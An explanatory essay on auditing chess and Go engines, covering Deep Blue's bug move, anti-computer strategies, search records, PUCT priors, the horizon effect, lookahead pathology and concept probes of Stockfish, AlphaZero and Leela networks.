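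The odd rook move in the first game of that match shows the risk of explaining moves from the outside. Deep Blue, playing Black, was losing when it moved a rook to d1 on move 44. The move did nothing to help, and Deep Blue's operators resigned after Kasparov's reply. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Kasparov and his assistant Frederic Friedel looked for a reason that night and found that a more natural rook move also lost. They concluded that Deep Blue must have calculated the defeat twenty or more moves ahead.

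Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's makers, gave Silver a different explanation, that a bug had left the program unable to select a move and it had picked one at random. In his memoir *Behind Deep Blue* (2002), Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, also blames a bug. Both accounts come from the team, and IBM hasn't released the program, so outsiders can't check the faulty code. They are still much more believable than Kasparov's theory, which required a search far deeper than the machine normally reached.

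Kasparov's mistake was reasonable. Deep Blue normally chose moves by searching and comparing scores, so an observer who knew this would look for a line of play that justified the move. None of the 8,000 feature values could have explained it, because the fault was in the code around them. Only evidence from inside the machine could show that. During the match, Kasparov asked for Deep Blue's logs because of moves in the second game, and IBM put them on its website afterwards. They record lines and scores examined during the search. With records like these, an auditor can at least check whether a move followed from the search, even without the program's code.

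### Beating engines with blocked positions

Bugs are accidents that programmers can remove once they know the cause. Anti-computer chess exploits a more lasting weakness in the engine's scoring rules. The player steers the game towards positions that those rules score inaccurately, often by locking the pawns together so that neither side can break through.

In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the leading chess engine, in a three-minute game online. Nakamura closed the position, gave up some material and then moved pieces back and forth. A chess game is a draw if each side makes fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. Rybka's evaluation put it ahead because of the extra material, so it scored a draw as worse than playing on. Shortly before the limit it pushed a pawn to keep the game going. This opened its own position, and Nakamura won after more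 than 250 moves. The danger was too many moves ahead for the search to reach, a problem chess programmers call the horizon effect.

In the classical Stockfish code, such a failure can follow from sensible rules. The scale factor reduces the score in several endgames that are hard to win, but none of its rules detects a locked middlegame. Extra material keeps its full middlegame value even if the pieces can't get through, and the space term gives each safe square more weight when more pawns are blocked.

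One rule does address aimless moves. The program multiplies the score by (195 − c)/211, where c is the number of single moves since the last capture or pawn move. The factor falls from 0.92 after a pawn move to 0.45 at the fifty-move limit. Suppose the engine has an advantage of 2 pawns and c is about to reach 98. Another waiting move leaves a score of 2 × 97/211 = 0.92. A pawn push that gives away 0.8 of a pawn resets c to zero, and the score is 1.2 × 195/211 = 1.11. Unless the search finds further trouble, the engine will choose the push, so a rule meant to discount an advantage that leads nowhere makes the engine give up most of a pawn to reset the count.

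So a careful reader of this code could have predicted this kind of mistake, but would still have had to run the engine on blocked positions to find examples.

Nakamura couldn't consult Rybka's source code, because Rybka was a commercial program and its author kept the code secret. Players knew that engines overvalued material in closed positions because they had watched engines do it for years, and they could have learned the same thing about a program of any design in the same way.

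Deep Blue's designers relied on experience too. Their slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, say they aimed to include every evaluation term found in chess books and to add terms for every known weakness of computers. These terms deal with failures that somebody has already seen. But the mathematician Claude Shannon had written in 1950, in a paper that Cafiero quotes, that "probably any chess principle can be contradicted by particular counterexamples." The designers seem to have expected some counterexamples, since they left connections on the chip for external hardware that could add terms if new weaknesses appeared.

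## What does a search tree reveal about a decision?

Deep Blue's published logs list lines of play with their scores, and any engine that searches can produce a similar record. The record includes the principal variation, which is the best line the search found for both sides, and can include scores for other moves. If a rejected move still looks good, an auditor can play it and run the engine again to see the reply. The output of a network that plays without search doesn't include the reply that makes a move bad.

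### An example of a rejected move

*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) describes a chess position in which Black's king is in check. Black can move the king to h8 or push a pawn to g6. A minimax search that looks two single moves ahead chooses the king move, while one that looks eight ahead chooses the pawn move.

An auditor can find out what is wrong with the king move by playing it and searching again. White replies by pushing a pawn to f5, which traps Black's rook. Black can gain time with a bishop check and then move the rook up the e-file, but White puts a rook on the same rank. Black then has to give up at least a queen and a rook for White's queen. If Black plays the pawn to g6 first, the push to f5 is harmless.

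Anyone with a chessboard can check this explanation. An auditor can also test it by removing White's f-pawn, after which the deeper search should no longer find this refutation. The search in the example used a hand-written evaluation, but a hybrid gives the same kind of line. A policy network might give the pawn move a probability of 70% and the king move 20%, but the auditor could not find f5 from those numbers.

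The principal variation shows the best line of play the search found for both sides, but the opponent may play differently. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) includes the record of one AlphaGo decision from an informal game against the European champion, Fan Hui. The record gives the networks' values and move probabilities, each move's share of the visits, and the principal variation. Fan Hui did not play the reply in that variation, but in his commentary after the game he said he preferred the move AlphaGo had predicted.

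### What the record leaves out

Alpha-beta pruning usually gives only a bound on a rejected move's value. In the example that introduced it, the program recorded move B as worth at most 2 and skipped the last position. If that position had been worth −50, B would have been a disaster, but the record would be the same. Software that reads engine output has to distinguish bounds from exact scores, and python-chess' *UCI engine communication* describes separate labels for lower and upper bounds.

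An auditor can have the engine report full scores for its best three or four moves. According to Stockfish's FAQ, this lowers the quality of the best move it finds, because the engine uses part of its search on the others. The auditor therefore sees a different search from the one that chose the move.

Pruning rules leave larger gaps in the search record. When Stockfish reports a depth of 50, it hasn't examined every line of 50 single moves. The Stockfish FAQ estimates the number of moves considered per position by taking the nth root of the number of nodes, where n is the depth, and gets about 1.5 for Stockfish 15.1 at high depths. At that rate, a search to depth 50 would cover roughly 1.5⁵⁰, or 640 million, positions. A full search with 35 moves in every position would cover about 10⁷⁷. If the rules removed the winning move, the record has no useful score for it.

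Even the part of the tree that the engine examines is too large for a person to read. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 searches over 500 million positions a second. Someone reading one position a second would need about sixteen years to read one second of search. Stockfish also doesn't keep the whole tree. It works through one line at a time and stores results in a table of limited size, where new entries replace old ones.

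Engines that use Monte Carlo tree search normally keep the tree in memory, along with each move's visit count and average value. Their trees are also smaller. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues illustrate one search from a game against Stockfish, in which AlphaZero considered pushing a pawn to c6 but eventually moved another pawn to d5 instead. The illustration shows the ten most visited positions after 100 passes, 1,000 passes and so on up to a million. This makes the change of plan easy to follow, but leaves out almost everything the search examined.

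A few of the lines an engine prints are complete enough to verify. Since version 17, Stockfish has printed every move up to checkmate when it reports a forced mate. A reader can play through the line to confirm that it ends in checkmate, but proving that the mate is forced also requires checking the defender's other replies.

### Research on explaining search

Baier and Kaisers, in *Explainable Search*, argue that a large search tree is also a black box. A tree with thousands of branches is hard to debug, even for the person who designed the search. Yet researchers had put much more work into explaining neural networks, partly because people tend to regard trees as readable. Baier and Kaisers also see an advantage in search, because an explanation can refer to the possible futures behind a choice, which systems that don't search never work out.

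Baier and Kaisers' next paper, *Towards Explainable MCTS* (2020), describes a working tool for two board games, Connect Four and Breakthrough. The tool cuts the search tree down to a few branches and summarises what happens in each. A user can ask why the program chose a move, why it didn't choose a particular alternative, or what it would do in a later position. To explain why the program didn't choose an alternative, the tool shows the most likely line after both the chosen move and the alternative. It also compares how often certain events followed each move in the simulated games, such as the capture of a piece or the completion of a particular row of four.

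People have to choose those events in advance, so the tool can miss a reason that isn't on the list. Users can still follow any branch to its end and see where the program relied on only a few passes. The paper also warns that two runs of the same search may build different trees, so an explanation has to come from the tree that produced the move.

Later work tries to make the answers easier to read or less dependent on the game. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025) looks for explanations in the techniques that programmers commonly add to the algorithm. *Enabling MCTS explainability* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) translates a user's requirements into logical statements, checks the tree against them and puts the results into sentences. In a survey of 82 people, participants clearly preferred these explanations to the alternatives. This is evidence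 that the text was satisfying to read, but the survey didn't test whether the stated reasons affected the program's choice.

In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) give the recorded tree to a large language model, which answers questions in ordinary language. Their system first checks whether the tree contains enough evidence for an answer, and extends the search if it doesn't. The extra branches can show whether the move was good, but an auditor needs to keep them separate from the original record, because they didn't exist when the program chose the move and so can't have contributed to the choice.

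### How a network steers the search

In an AlphaZero-style engine, the tree may contain almost nothing about a good move because the network directed the search elsewhere. At each position, a pass follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions reached through the move so far, and P(a) is the probability that the policy gives the move, called its prior. The move has had n(a) of the N visits to all moves, and c sets the weight of the second term. That term favours moves with a high prior and shrinks as a move collects visits. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) explains that this rule, called PUCT, lets the program pass over weak moves without calculating what happens after them.

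The same saving can hide a strong move. Suppose a position has two legal moves. The obvious one has a policy prior of 0.99, and its value stays at 0.20. The other is a winning sacrifice with a prior of 0.01, but the network values it at −0.40 for the first ten visits because of the lost piece. Let c be 2, and let unvisited moves have a value of 0, the same as a draw.

After 260 passes, all through the obvious move, the two totals are:

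- Obvious move: 0.20 + 2 · 0.99 · √260 / 261 = 0.3223
- Sacrifice: 0 + 2 · 0.01 · √260 / 1 = 0.3225

On the next pass, the program tries the sacrifice and gets a value of −0.40. It then returns to the obvious move for more than 3,700 passes. The table compares this search with one in which the network gives the sacrifice a prior of 0.20 and the obvious move 0.80.

| Visit to the sacrifice | Earlier passes with a prior of 0.01 | Earlier passes with a prior of 0.20 |
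|---|---|---|
| First | 260 | 5 |
| Second | 3,987 | 23 |
| Tenth | About 92,000 | About 300 |

With 800 passes, the number AlphaZero used for each move in self-play, the search would visit the sacrifice once and play the obvious move. Lowering the prior by a factor of 20 delays the tenth visit by a factor of about 300. The delay is longer if a later move in the winning line also has a low prior, because the rule applies at every position.

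Working engines differ in the details. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) uses a c that starts at 2.5 and grows to about 4.2 by 92,000 visits, which would make the later visits happen sooner. Leela gives unvisited moves a different kind of provisional value. It also stops searching early once no other move can overtake the most visited one, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, so a rarely visited move may never get its later visits.

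An auditor can trace part of this failure. The record shows that the search visited the sacrifice once and that its prior was 0.01. If the auditor raises the prior to 0.20, runs the search again and gets the sacrifice, the low prior was the cause. The tree doesn't show why the network assigned that prior, even though the network's priors help determine which lines the tree contains.

AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol in the fourth game of their 2016 match may be an example. Lee's move 78 turned the game, and experts considered AlphaGo's moves from 79 to 87 poor. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that the search had pruned move 78 as irrelevant because it was so unlike earlier positions. AlphaGo's published selection rule never deletes a legal move, so a very low prior is a more likely explanation. The 2022 account relies on press reports, and confirming the cause would require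 the visit counts and priors from that search.

It can also be hard to tell whether a fault lies in the network or the search. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, where they used language models to write search programs and evaluation rules for many games. Depending on the evaluation's accuracy, a mediocre search can do well and a good one can fail, so they compared evaluations using one fixed search program. An auditor can do the same with a hybrid because its two parts are separate programs.

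### How search treats evaluation errors

Search can correct an evaluation error if it looks far enough ahead to expose the error. In the trapped rook example, the shallow search overrated the king move, but the deeper search went far enough to find the loss of material.

The chosen move's score also tends to be too high, because a move can score highest either because it is the best or because the evaluation function overrated it. Suppose ten moves are equally good, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of half a pawn. The largest of the ten errors averages about 1.54 standard deviations, so the chosen move's score will be too high by about 0.77 pawns on average.

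Searching one move further, to include the opponent's reply, can reverse this bias, because minimax assumes the reply with the lowest score. If each of the ten moves has ten replies and all hundred resulting positions are equally good, the search takes the highest of ten minimums, and its result is about 0.7 standard deviations too low on average.

Real errors are less independent than this. If a network overrates a certain kind of attack, it will probably overrate it in all ten positions, and the shared part of the error won't affect how the moves rank against each other. But search can't remove that shared error by comparing the positions, or by averaging their values as Monte Carlo tree search does. It can expose the error only by following a line that leads out of that kind of position.

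Nim is an extreme case. Players take counters from heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A short calculation gives the right move. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim. On small boards and near the end of the game, the program could search every line. On larger boards, its value estimates were often no better than random guesses, and its policy gave the search no useful guidance. Chess and Go networks make mistakes that are less basic, though Zhou and Riis see a connection between the failures in Nim and the attacks that have beaten KataGo.

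Stockfish 18 has a feature called correction history, which is meant to correct shared errors by adjusting the evaluation according to patterns found earlier in the same search. This may improve the scores, but it makes them harder to audit because a position's score depends on what the engine examined before it.

### The horizon effect and fortresses

Rybka failed to detect the danger in Nakamura's 2008 game because of the horizon effect, which can also make an engine give material away. Suppose Black has a trapped bishop, worth three pawns, and White can capture it within the four single moves that the program examines. Black can first give up a pawn in a way that forces White to take it, which adds two single moves and pushes the loss of the bishop outside the search. The program compares a loss of three pawns with a loss of one and gives up the pawn. The bishop is still trapped, so Black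 loses it too and ends up four pawns down.

Quiescence search and following checks beyond the normal depth both reduce the horizon effect, in which a search stops just before something important happens. An auditor can look for this by playing the principal variation to its end and starting a new search there. A sharp drop in the score suggests that the first search stopped too early.

A fortress is a defensive position that the stronger side can't break into, even with extra material. If an engine wrongly scores a fortress as winning, a deeper search may only seem to confirm the mistake, because every position within reach has the same extra material and much the same score. The draw by the fifty-move rule may be a hundred single moves away. The search record can still hint at a fortress when the principal variation shuffles pieces back and forth and the score hardly changes. Stockfish's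 developers say that version 18 evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions because of correction history and other search changes, but their announcement gives no measurement for fortresses alone.

### Search traps

A search can miss errors that are only a few moves deep. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) call a position a "search trap" if the last move gave the opponent a forced win. A trap's level is the length of that win, and minimax needs to look six single moves ahead to detect a level-5 trap. In about 12% of positions taken 47 single moves into 200 grandmaster games, the player to move could fall into a trap of level 5 or less.

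The researchers tested UCT, an early form of Monte Carlo tree search without a neural network. It detected level-3 traps but was likely to miss deeper ones. On a scale where −1 is a certain loss, it valued one level-7 trap at +0.004 and its preferred move at +0.011. In another test, the search started inside the trap and examined ten times as many positions as minimax needed, but its estimates for traps of level 5 and above usually stayed far too high.

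Averaging helps explain the result. Suppose a blunder allows thirty replies, of which one wins for the opponent and the other 29 each leave the blundering side with a value of 0.20. After one visit to each reply, the average is (29 × 0.20 − 1) / 30 = 0.16, which makes the blunder look sound. Minimax would return −1. UCT should eventually send most of its visits to the winning reply, but the early average can make it less likely to return to the move at all.

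A better evaluation didn't solve the problem in chess. In a 2012 paper, Ramanujan and colleagues gave UCT the hand-written evaluation from the program GNU Chess. With 50,000 passes, UCT played only about as well as a minimax search that looked ahead one move by each side. Because both searches used the same evaluation, this comparison isolates the search method better than a match between AlphaZero and Stockfish.

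The weakness isn't universal, though. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) reports a failed attempt to construct a trap that would trouble the search in Breakthrough. More sensible simulated moves and a solver that marks proven wins and losses in the tree both handled shallow traps. AlphaZero later played chess extremely well with Monte Carlo tree search, so a good policy evidently avoids most traps. The search can still fall into one if the policy gives the refutation a very low prior.

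### When deeper search makes worse choices

In the early 1980s, researchers including Dana Nau and Judea Pearl studied artificial games in which deeper minimax searches made worse decisions, an effect called minimax pathology or lookahead pathology. In a small example of how this can happen, every position has two moves, and a player in a winning position always has exactly one move that keeps the win. An evaluation function labels each position as won or lost, with an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

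A program that looks one move ahead compares the labels of the two resulting positions and tosses a coin if they match. It picks the losing move 10% of the time. Now let it look two moves ahead:

1. After the right move, both of the opponent's replies lose. The search recognises this only if both labels are correct, so it misjudges the move with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%.
2. After the wrong move, one reply wins for the opponent. The search misses this only if it mislabels that reply and labels the other correctly, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%.
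3. With coin tosses for ties, the chance of choosing the losing move is the average of the two error rates, or 14%.

Searching one move deeper made the program worse because a single false label was enough to make the right move look bad. In real games, neighbouring positions usually have similar values, which makes such reversals less common. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes a 2010 analysis by Nau and colleagues that found this pathology strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions and coarse evaluations. The 2010 analysis also found it in certain parts of chess, but not as a widespread problem.

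Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for the effect in UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search. They generated artificial games with different shares of losing moves and ran 500 games for each combination of settings, with up to 100,000 passes per decision. When every wrong move in a winning position lost the game, UCT's decisions got worse with more search at every setting they tried. Alpha-beta search also showed the effect, particularly when at least 70% of the wrong moves lost.

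In 40–50% of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, more than 90% of the alternative moves changed the result, as judged by deep Stockfish searches. Their artificial games kept the same share of losing moves from beginning to end, but real games don't, so chess engines won't necessarily get worse with more search in all those positions. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend measuring accuracy at several amounts of search before relying on such a program. An auditor who reruns a doubtful decision can likewise compare several depths instead of assuming that the deepest search is right.

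## What has been found inside learned evaluation functions?

An auditor who traces a move through a search tree eventually reaches a score from the evaluation function, which in hybrid engines is a neural network. Nobody wrote down what these networks measure, so researchers have had to look for familiar chess concepts in their outputs and internal calculations.

### How an NNUE scores a position

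The network that Stockfish adopted in 2020 scores a position in four steps:

1. The program describes the board twice, once for each king. Each description has 41,024 inputs, and each input stands for a combination such as "White's king is on g1 and a white knight is on e5". The input is 1 if the combination is on the board and 0 if it isn't. At most 30 inputs are 1, one for every piece except the kings.
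2. Each input has 256 weights in the first layer. The program adds up the weights of the inputs that are 1, which gives 256 totals for each king.
3. It replaces negative totals with zero, caps large ones and passes all 512 to a layer of 32 units. Each unit calculates its own weighted sum. Another layer of 32 units then does the same with the results.
4. A last weighted sum turns those 32 numbers into one score.

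The first layer has about 10.5 million weights. The later layers have only 17,440, based on the sizes in *Stockfish NNUE*, a copy of a Chess Programming Wiki page. Calculating the first layer from scratch for every position would be slow, but cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) points out that an ordinary move changes only two inputs in each description. When a knight goes from g1 to f3, the program subtracts the 256 weights for g1 and adds the 256 for f3. For both descriptions, that takes 1,024 additions and subtractions, compared with about 15,000 to start again with all the pieces on the board. A king move changes every combination that includes that king, so the program recalculates that king's totals from scratch.

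*Chess AI* (2021) describes NNUE as a "search depth multiplier" because the first chess networks learned from the scores of moderately deep Stockfish searches. The network's immediate score therefore replaces some of the search.

Stockfish's developers have since enlarged the network. A later copy of the source code, Stockfish's *nnue architecture*, has 3,072 totals for each king instead of 256. Newer versions also have eight sets of later layers and use one set at a time, depending on how many pieces are on the board. Stockfish 18 added inputs for threatened pieces, which Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) describes as pairs of pieces on particular squares. Stockfish 19 removed some redundant threat inputs and added others for pairs of pawns. People chose all these inputs and can say what each one stands for, but training set the weights.

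### Why a small network is hard to read

A made-up unit shows the difficulty. Suppose it starts at −10, adds 6 if White has a queen on h5, and adds 7 if White has a knight on g5. Negative totals become zero, so either piece alone gives 0, but both together give 3. The knight therefore affects this unit's output only when the queen is also there.

Each total in the first layer has 41,024 possible inputs and affects all 32 units in the next layer, some positively and some negatively. That makes it harder to label than a unit with two inputs, which a person could call "queen and knight near the king". To value a white knight on e5, an auditor would have to start with 16,384 weights, 256 for each square White's king could be on, for just one of the two descriptions. The effect of those weights also depends on every other piece on the board.

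King safety in the classical evaluation had a similar problem, because a rook check lowered the score more when the king was already in danger. But that interaction was confined to one named term with a written formula, whereas an NNUE has such interactions throughout and its units have no names.

Newer networks also send a value for each piece and square straight to the output, bypassing the later layers. This part is easier for an auditor to read because it is a weighted sum, much like the old piece values, but it is only part of the score.

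### Comparing Stockfish's two evaluations

For a few years Stockfish contained both a classical evaluation and a neural network, so researchers could compare their scores on the same positions without any search. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) scored 100,000 positions with both evaluations in Stockfish 14.1. They then fitted a linear surrogate, a weighted sum of the classical evaluation's 13 terms that imitates the network's scores as closely as it can.

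The usual measure of such a fit is r², which is 0 if the surrogate does no better than guessing the average score every time and 1 if it matches every score exactly. Pálsson and Björnsson report an r² below 0.5.

Pálsson and Björnsson also estimated how much each term contributed, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. Suppose material alone gives an r² of 0.50, king safety alone gives 0.20, and the two together give 0.60. Material adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. King safety adds 0.20 or 0.10, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.60. With 13 terms there are over six billion possible orders, so they estimated the values from a sample of orders.

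| Term | Classical evaluation | Network | Network ÷ classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 | 0.72 |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 | 1.27 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 | 0.23 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.52 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 | 1.23 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Seven other terms | 0.038 | 0.013 | 0.34 |

The classical column adds up to 1 because the classical score is the sum of its terms. The network's column adds up to about 0.75, which conflicts with the reported r² of less than 0.5. The classical terms may therefore explain between about half and three-quarters of the variation in the network's scores, leaving at least about a quarter that no mix of these terms accounts for.

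The classical king safety term explains only 0.23 times as much of the network's score as it does of the classical score. However, when Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions in which the two evaluations gave a clear advantage to opposite sides, they found that the classical one often overrated immediate attacks on the king by a rook or queen, which the network scored more realistically. The network apparently measures king safety in some other way, which the surrogate can't describe because it contains only the old formula.

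In the same positions, the network was better at scoring forks (attacks on two pieces at once), mating attacks and pawns that could promote than the classical evaluation, which needed a search to find these threats. The comparison was by inspection, so it gives examples but doesn't measure how often the network gets such positions right.

This ability can make a search record less informative. With the classical evaluation, the engine has to search as far as a fork before the score changes, so the fork appears in the tree. An NNUE may lower the score one or two moves earlier, and the search can then reject the line before it reaches the fork. An auditor then sees a low score with no moves to explain it, and has to search further from that position to find the reason.

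### Concept probes and their reliability

A concept probe uses the numbers inside the network, whereas a surrogate uses only its final score. Researchers run the network on many positions, record the outputs of one layer, and train a separate small model to predict a concept, such as whether White has two bishops, from those outputs. If the probe does well on new positions, the layer contains information about that concept.

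Pálsson and Björnsson probed Stockfish's network at its input and after its first layer. The probes predicted every concept better after the first layer. For the classical "winnable" term, which estimates whether the leading side can make progress, accuracy rose more than fourfold. Since the inputs already determine the value of every concept, the layer must have rearranged existing information into a form that a simple probe could use.

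A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the concept. Pálsson and Björnsson tested this in a follow-up, *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024). They chose six concepts and trained a new Stockfish 15.1 network for each, leaving out every training position that contained the concept. Each network then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the positions. Both sides searched to the same depth, so the networks' speed didn't affect the results.

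| Concept missing from the training data | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The researchers designed the concept in the last row to be useless, and its loss was within the margin of error. The changes to the networks also made sense. The network trained without examples of a queen advantage valued a queen at about half a pawn less than the normal network did.

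Probe accuracy on the normal network correlated with these losses at about 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. This is weak support for using probes to judge a concept's importance, because with only six concepts, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in eight. The probes also detected bishop pairs and knight pairs almost equally well, although the loss in points was twice as large for bishop pairs.

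Pálsson and Björnsson probed the normal network and the one trained without the concept, and subtracted one accuracy from the other. The difference was a better measure, with a correlation of up to 0.92 with the loss in Elo. But an auditor using this method has to train a new network for every concept, and could then measure the loss directly by having the two networks play each other.

Probes can also miss information that is present. In another experiment, a network learned to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and rebuild it from them almost perfectly, so the numbers must have recorded whether White had a queen. But as training continued, a linear probe (one that can only calculate a weighted sum) got worse at detecting the queen, while a probe with its own small neural network could still detect it. More flexible probes have the opposite risk, because they may compute a concept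 themselves instead of finding it in the network.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero and Leela

Stockfish's networks unsurprisingly share some concepts with the other engines whose scores they learned from. AlphaZero is a harder test because it learned only from games against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed each of the network's 20 main layers at many points during training. They looked for the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation and 116 simpler features, such as forks and pins.

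Probes found many of the concepts in a trained network. A linear probe on its tenth layer predicted Stockfish 8's total score with an r² above 0.75. Another probe detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network calculates at least one move ahead. Researchers have since tested Leela's network for look-ahead more directly.

The probes predicted threats and material imbalance best from the early layers, and much worse from later ones. AlphaZero may use these concepts as intermediate steps and then discard them, or it may store them in a form that a linear probe can't detect. A few pawn features were hard to predict from any layer.

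McGrath and colleagues also fitted a surrogate to AlphaZero's value output at different stages of training. Material began to matter after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. Before seeing these measurements, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, studied 100 random games between each pair of successive versions and came to a similar view. He concluded that the earliest version misjudged exchanges of material and that the later ones differed mainly in how well they handled attacks on the king. Because Kramnik didn't use the probes, his account is some of the best evidence that the concepts describe real differences in play.

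Probes that test for a given concept can find only what somebody has already defined. Lisa Schut and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier AlphaZero study, looked for new concepts. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) explains the general method. From one starting position, the researchers take a good line of play and some worse ones. They then train a linear probe to tell from the network's internal numbers whether a later position belongs to the good line or a worse one. The pattern that separates the two kinds of line is a possible concept, even if chess players have no name for it.

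Schut's team taught top grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, and Pálsson and Björnsson report that the teaching succeeded. People can therefore learn at least some of what the network encodes. But a grandmaster who recognises one of these concepts in a new position still doesn't know whether it caused AlphaZero's move there.

Poupart applied a related method to Leela, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's internal numbers from a small selection of features. A person then looks at the positions in which a feature is most active and tries to name it. One feature seemed to respond to protected pieces and another to threats by rooks, but Poupart picked these examples by hand. Together, the features were little help in identifying good lines. A probe that used them to label positions as part of a good line was right 58% of the time, compared with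 about half the time for guessing.

### Concepts in Chess960

Chess960 is chess with the pieces behind the pawns shuffled before the game, so memorised openings are of little use. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues used it to test whether a network's concepts carry over to unfamiliar positions. They studied the search-free network of Ruoss and colleagues, which is much weaker at Chess960 than at ordinary chess. Strong players labelled 240 Chess960 positions with six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts.

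On ordinary positions, the best probes of the early layers were right about 80–85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had fallen to 50–65%, where 50% is what guessing would give. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift away from human concepts towards "alien" ones. AlphaZero's later layers showed a similar fall for some concepts, but the information may still be there in a more complicated form. Lomasov and colleagues also tried a more flexible probe, and its accuracy fell in deeper layers too. But it did worse than the simple probes even in ordinary chess, so it may have had too few examples to learn from.

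The researchers also trained probes on ordinary positions and tested them on Chess960. Accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. They describe the overall drop as 10–20%, but their results show falls of between 1 and 12 percentage points. They attribute the falls to patterns the network memorised, but the probes may also have contributed by learning patterns that are common in ordinary positions. Probes trained only on Chess960 were often even less accurate, but they had just 40 examples of each concept.

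The network's poor results at Chess960 suggest more strongly than the probes do that its skill depends on familiar positions. An auditor could have found that weakness by having the network play some Chess960 games.

### Predicting behaviour from concepts

Concept studies can support rough forecasts. A reader of the comparison of Stockfish's evaluations can expect the network to favour extra material and passed pawns, and to rate a single rook or queen near the king as less dangerous than the classical evaluation does.

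Forecasting moves takes far more precision. If a surrogate has an r² of 0.75, its typical error is half the typical spread of the network's scores, because √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5. If those scores typically vary by three pawns, the surrogate will often be wrong by a pawn and a half. Some of this error cancels when an auditor compares two similar positions, but an engine may choose between moves whose scores differ by a few hundredths of a pawn.

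Networks with similar concepts can still favor different moves. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times with the same method but different random starting weights. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of the networks gave Black's knight move to f6 a probability of about 90%. The other two gave it less than 8% and favored moving a pawn to a6. Both moves are good, so the choice hardly affects the result of the game. When the researchers repeated their probes on a second training run, the concepts developed in almost the same way as before. Knowing the training method and the concepts would therefore not have been enough to predict which move a network favored.

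The surrogate's largest errors may be more useful to an auditor than its average accuracy, because a pattern among them shows what kind of position to test next. When McGrath and colleagues predicted Stockfish 8's score from AlphaZero's internal numbers, 12 of the worst errors favoured White too much. In all 12 positions, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation did not need to include that capture because its search plays out captures before scoring a position, whereas AlphaZero's network had to include it in its own evaluation.

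Forecasts of this kind also go out of date. The published comparisons cover Stockfish 14.1 and 15.1, and the network has gained new inputs since then. Anyone repeating the work on the current network would need an older version of Stockfish to supply the classical scores.

To test whether a concept caused a decision, an auditor has to change the concept, and McGrath and colleagues explain why this is difficult in chess. Suppose a queen is shielding its king from attack and the auditor wants to know how much the threat to the queen matters. Moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check, so two concepts change at once. The auditor could instead change the numbers inside the network that seem to represent the threat, but this may create a combination that no real position would produce, which could make the network's output meaningless.

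## How do networks choose moves without a search program?

An engine that plays from its policy alone produces no lines of play for an auditor to read. Researchers have therefore examined Leela's network for signs that it computes later moves, as a search program would.

### The strength of search-free play

Ruoss and colleagues trained their network to imitate Stockfish 16's scores for every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. Producing the scores took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. The resulting program reached its rating of 2895 against people in blitz chess, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game.

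Two pieces of hand-written code helped the network. The first scores a move at 50% if it would repeat a position for the third time and draw the game, which the network can't detect because it receives only the current position. The second helps finish won games. The network sorts winning chances into 128 equal bins, so a checkmate in three moves falls in the same top bin as one in five. Because the network also has no record of its earlier choices, it can switch between winning plans and never finish the game. When its five best moves all score above 99%, the program uses Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them. The rating of 2895 therefore includes some help from an engine that searches.

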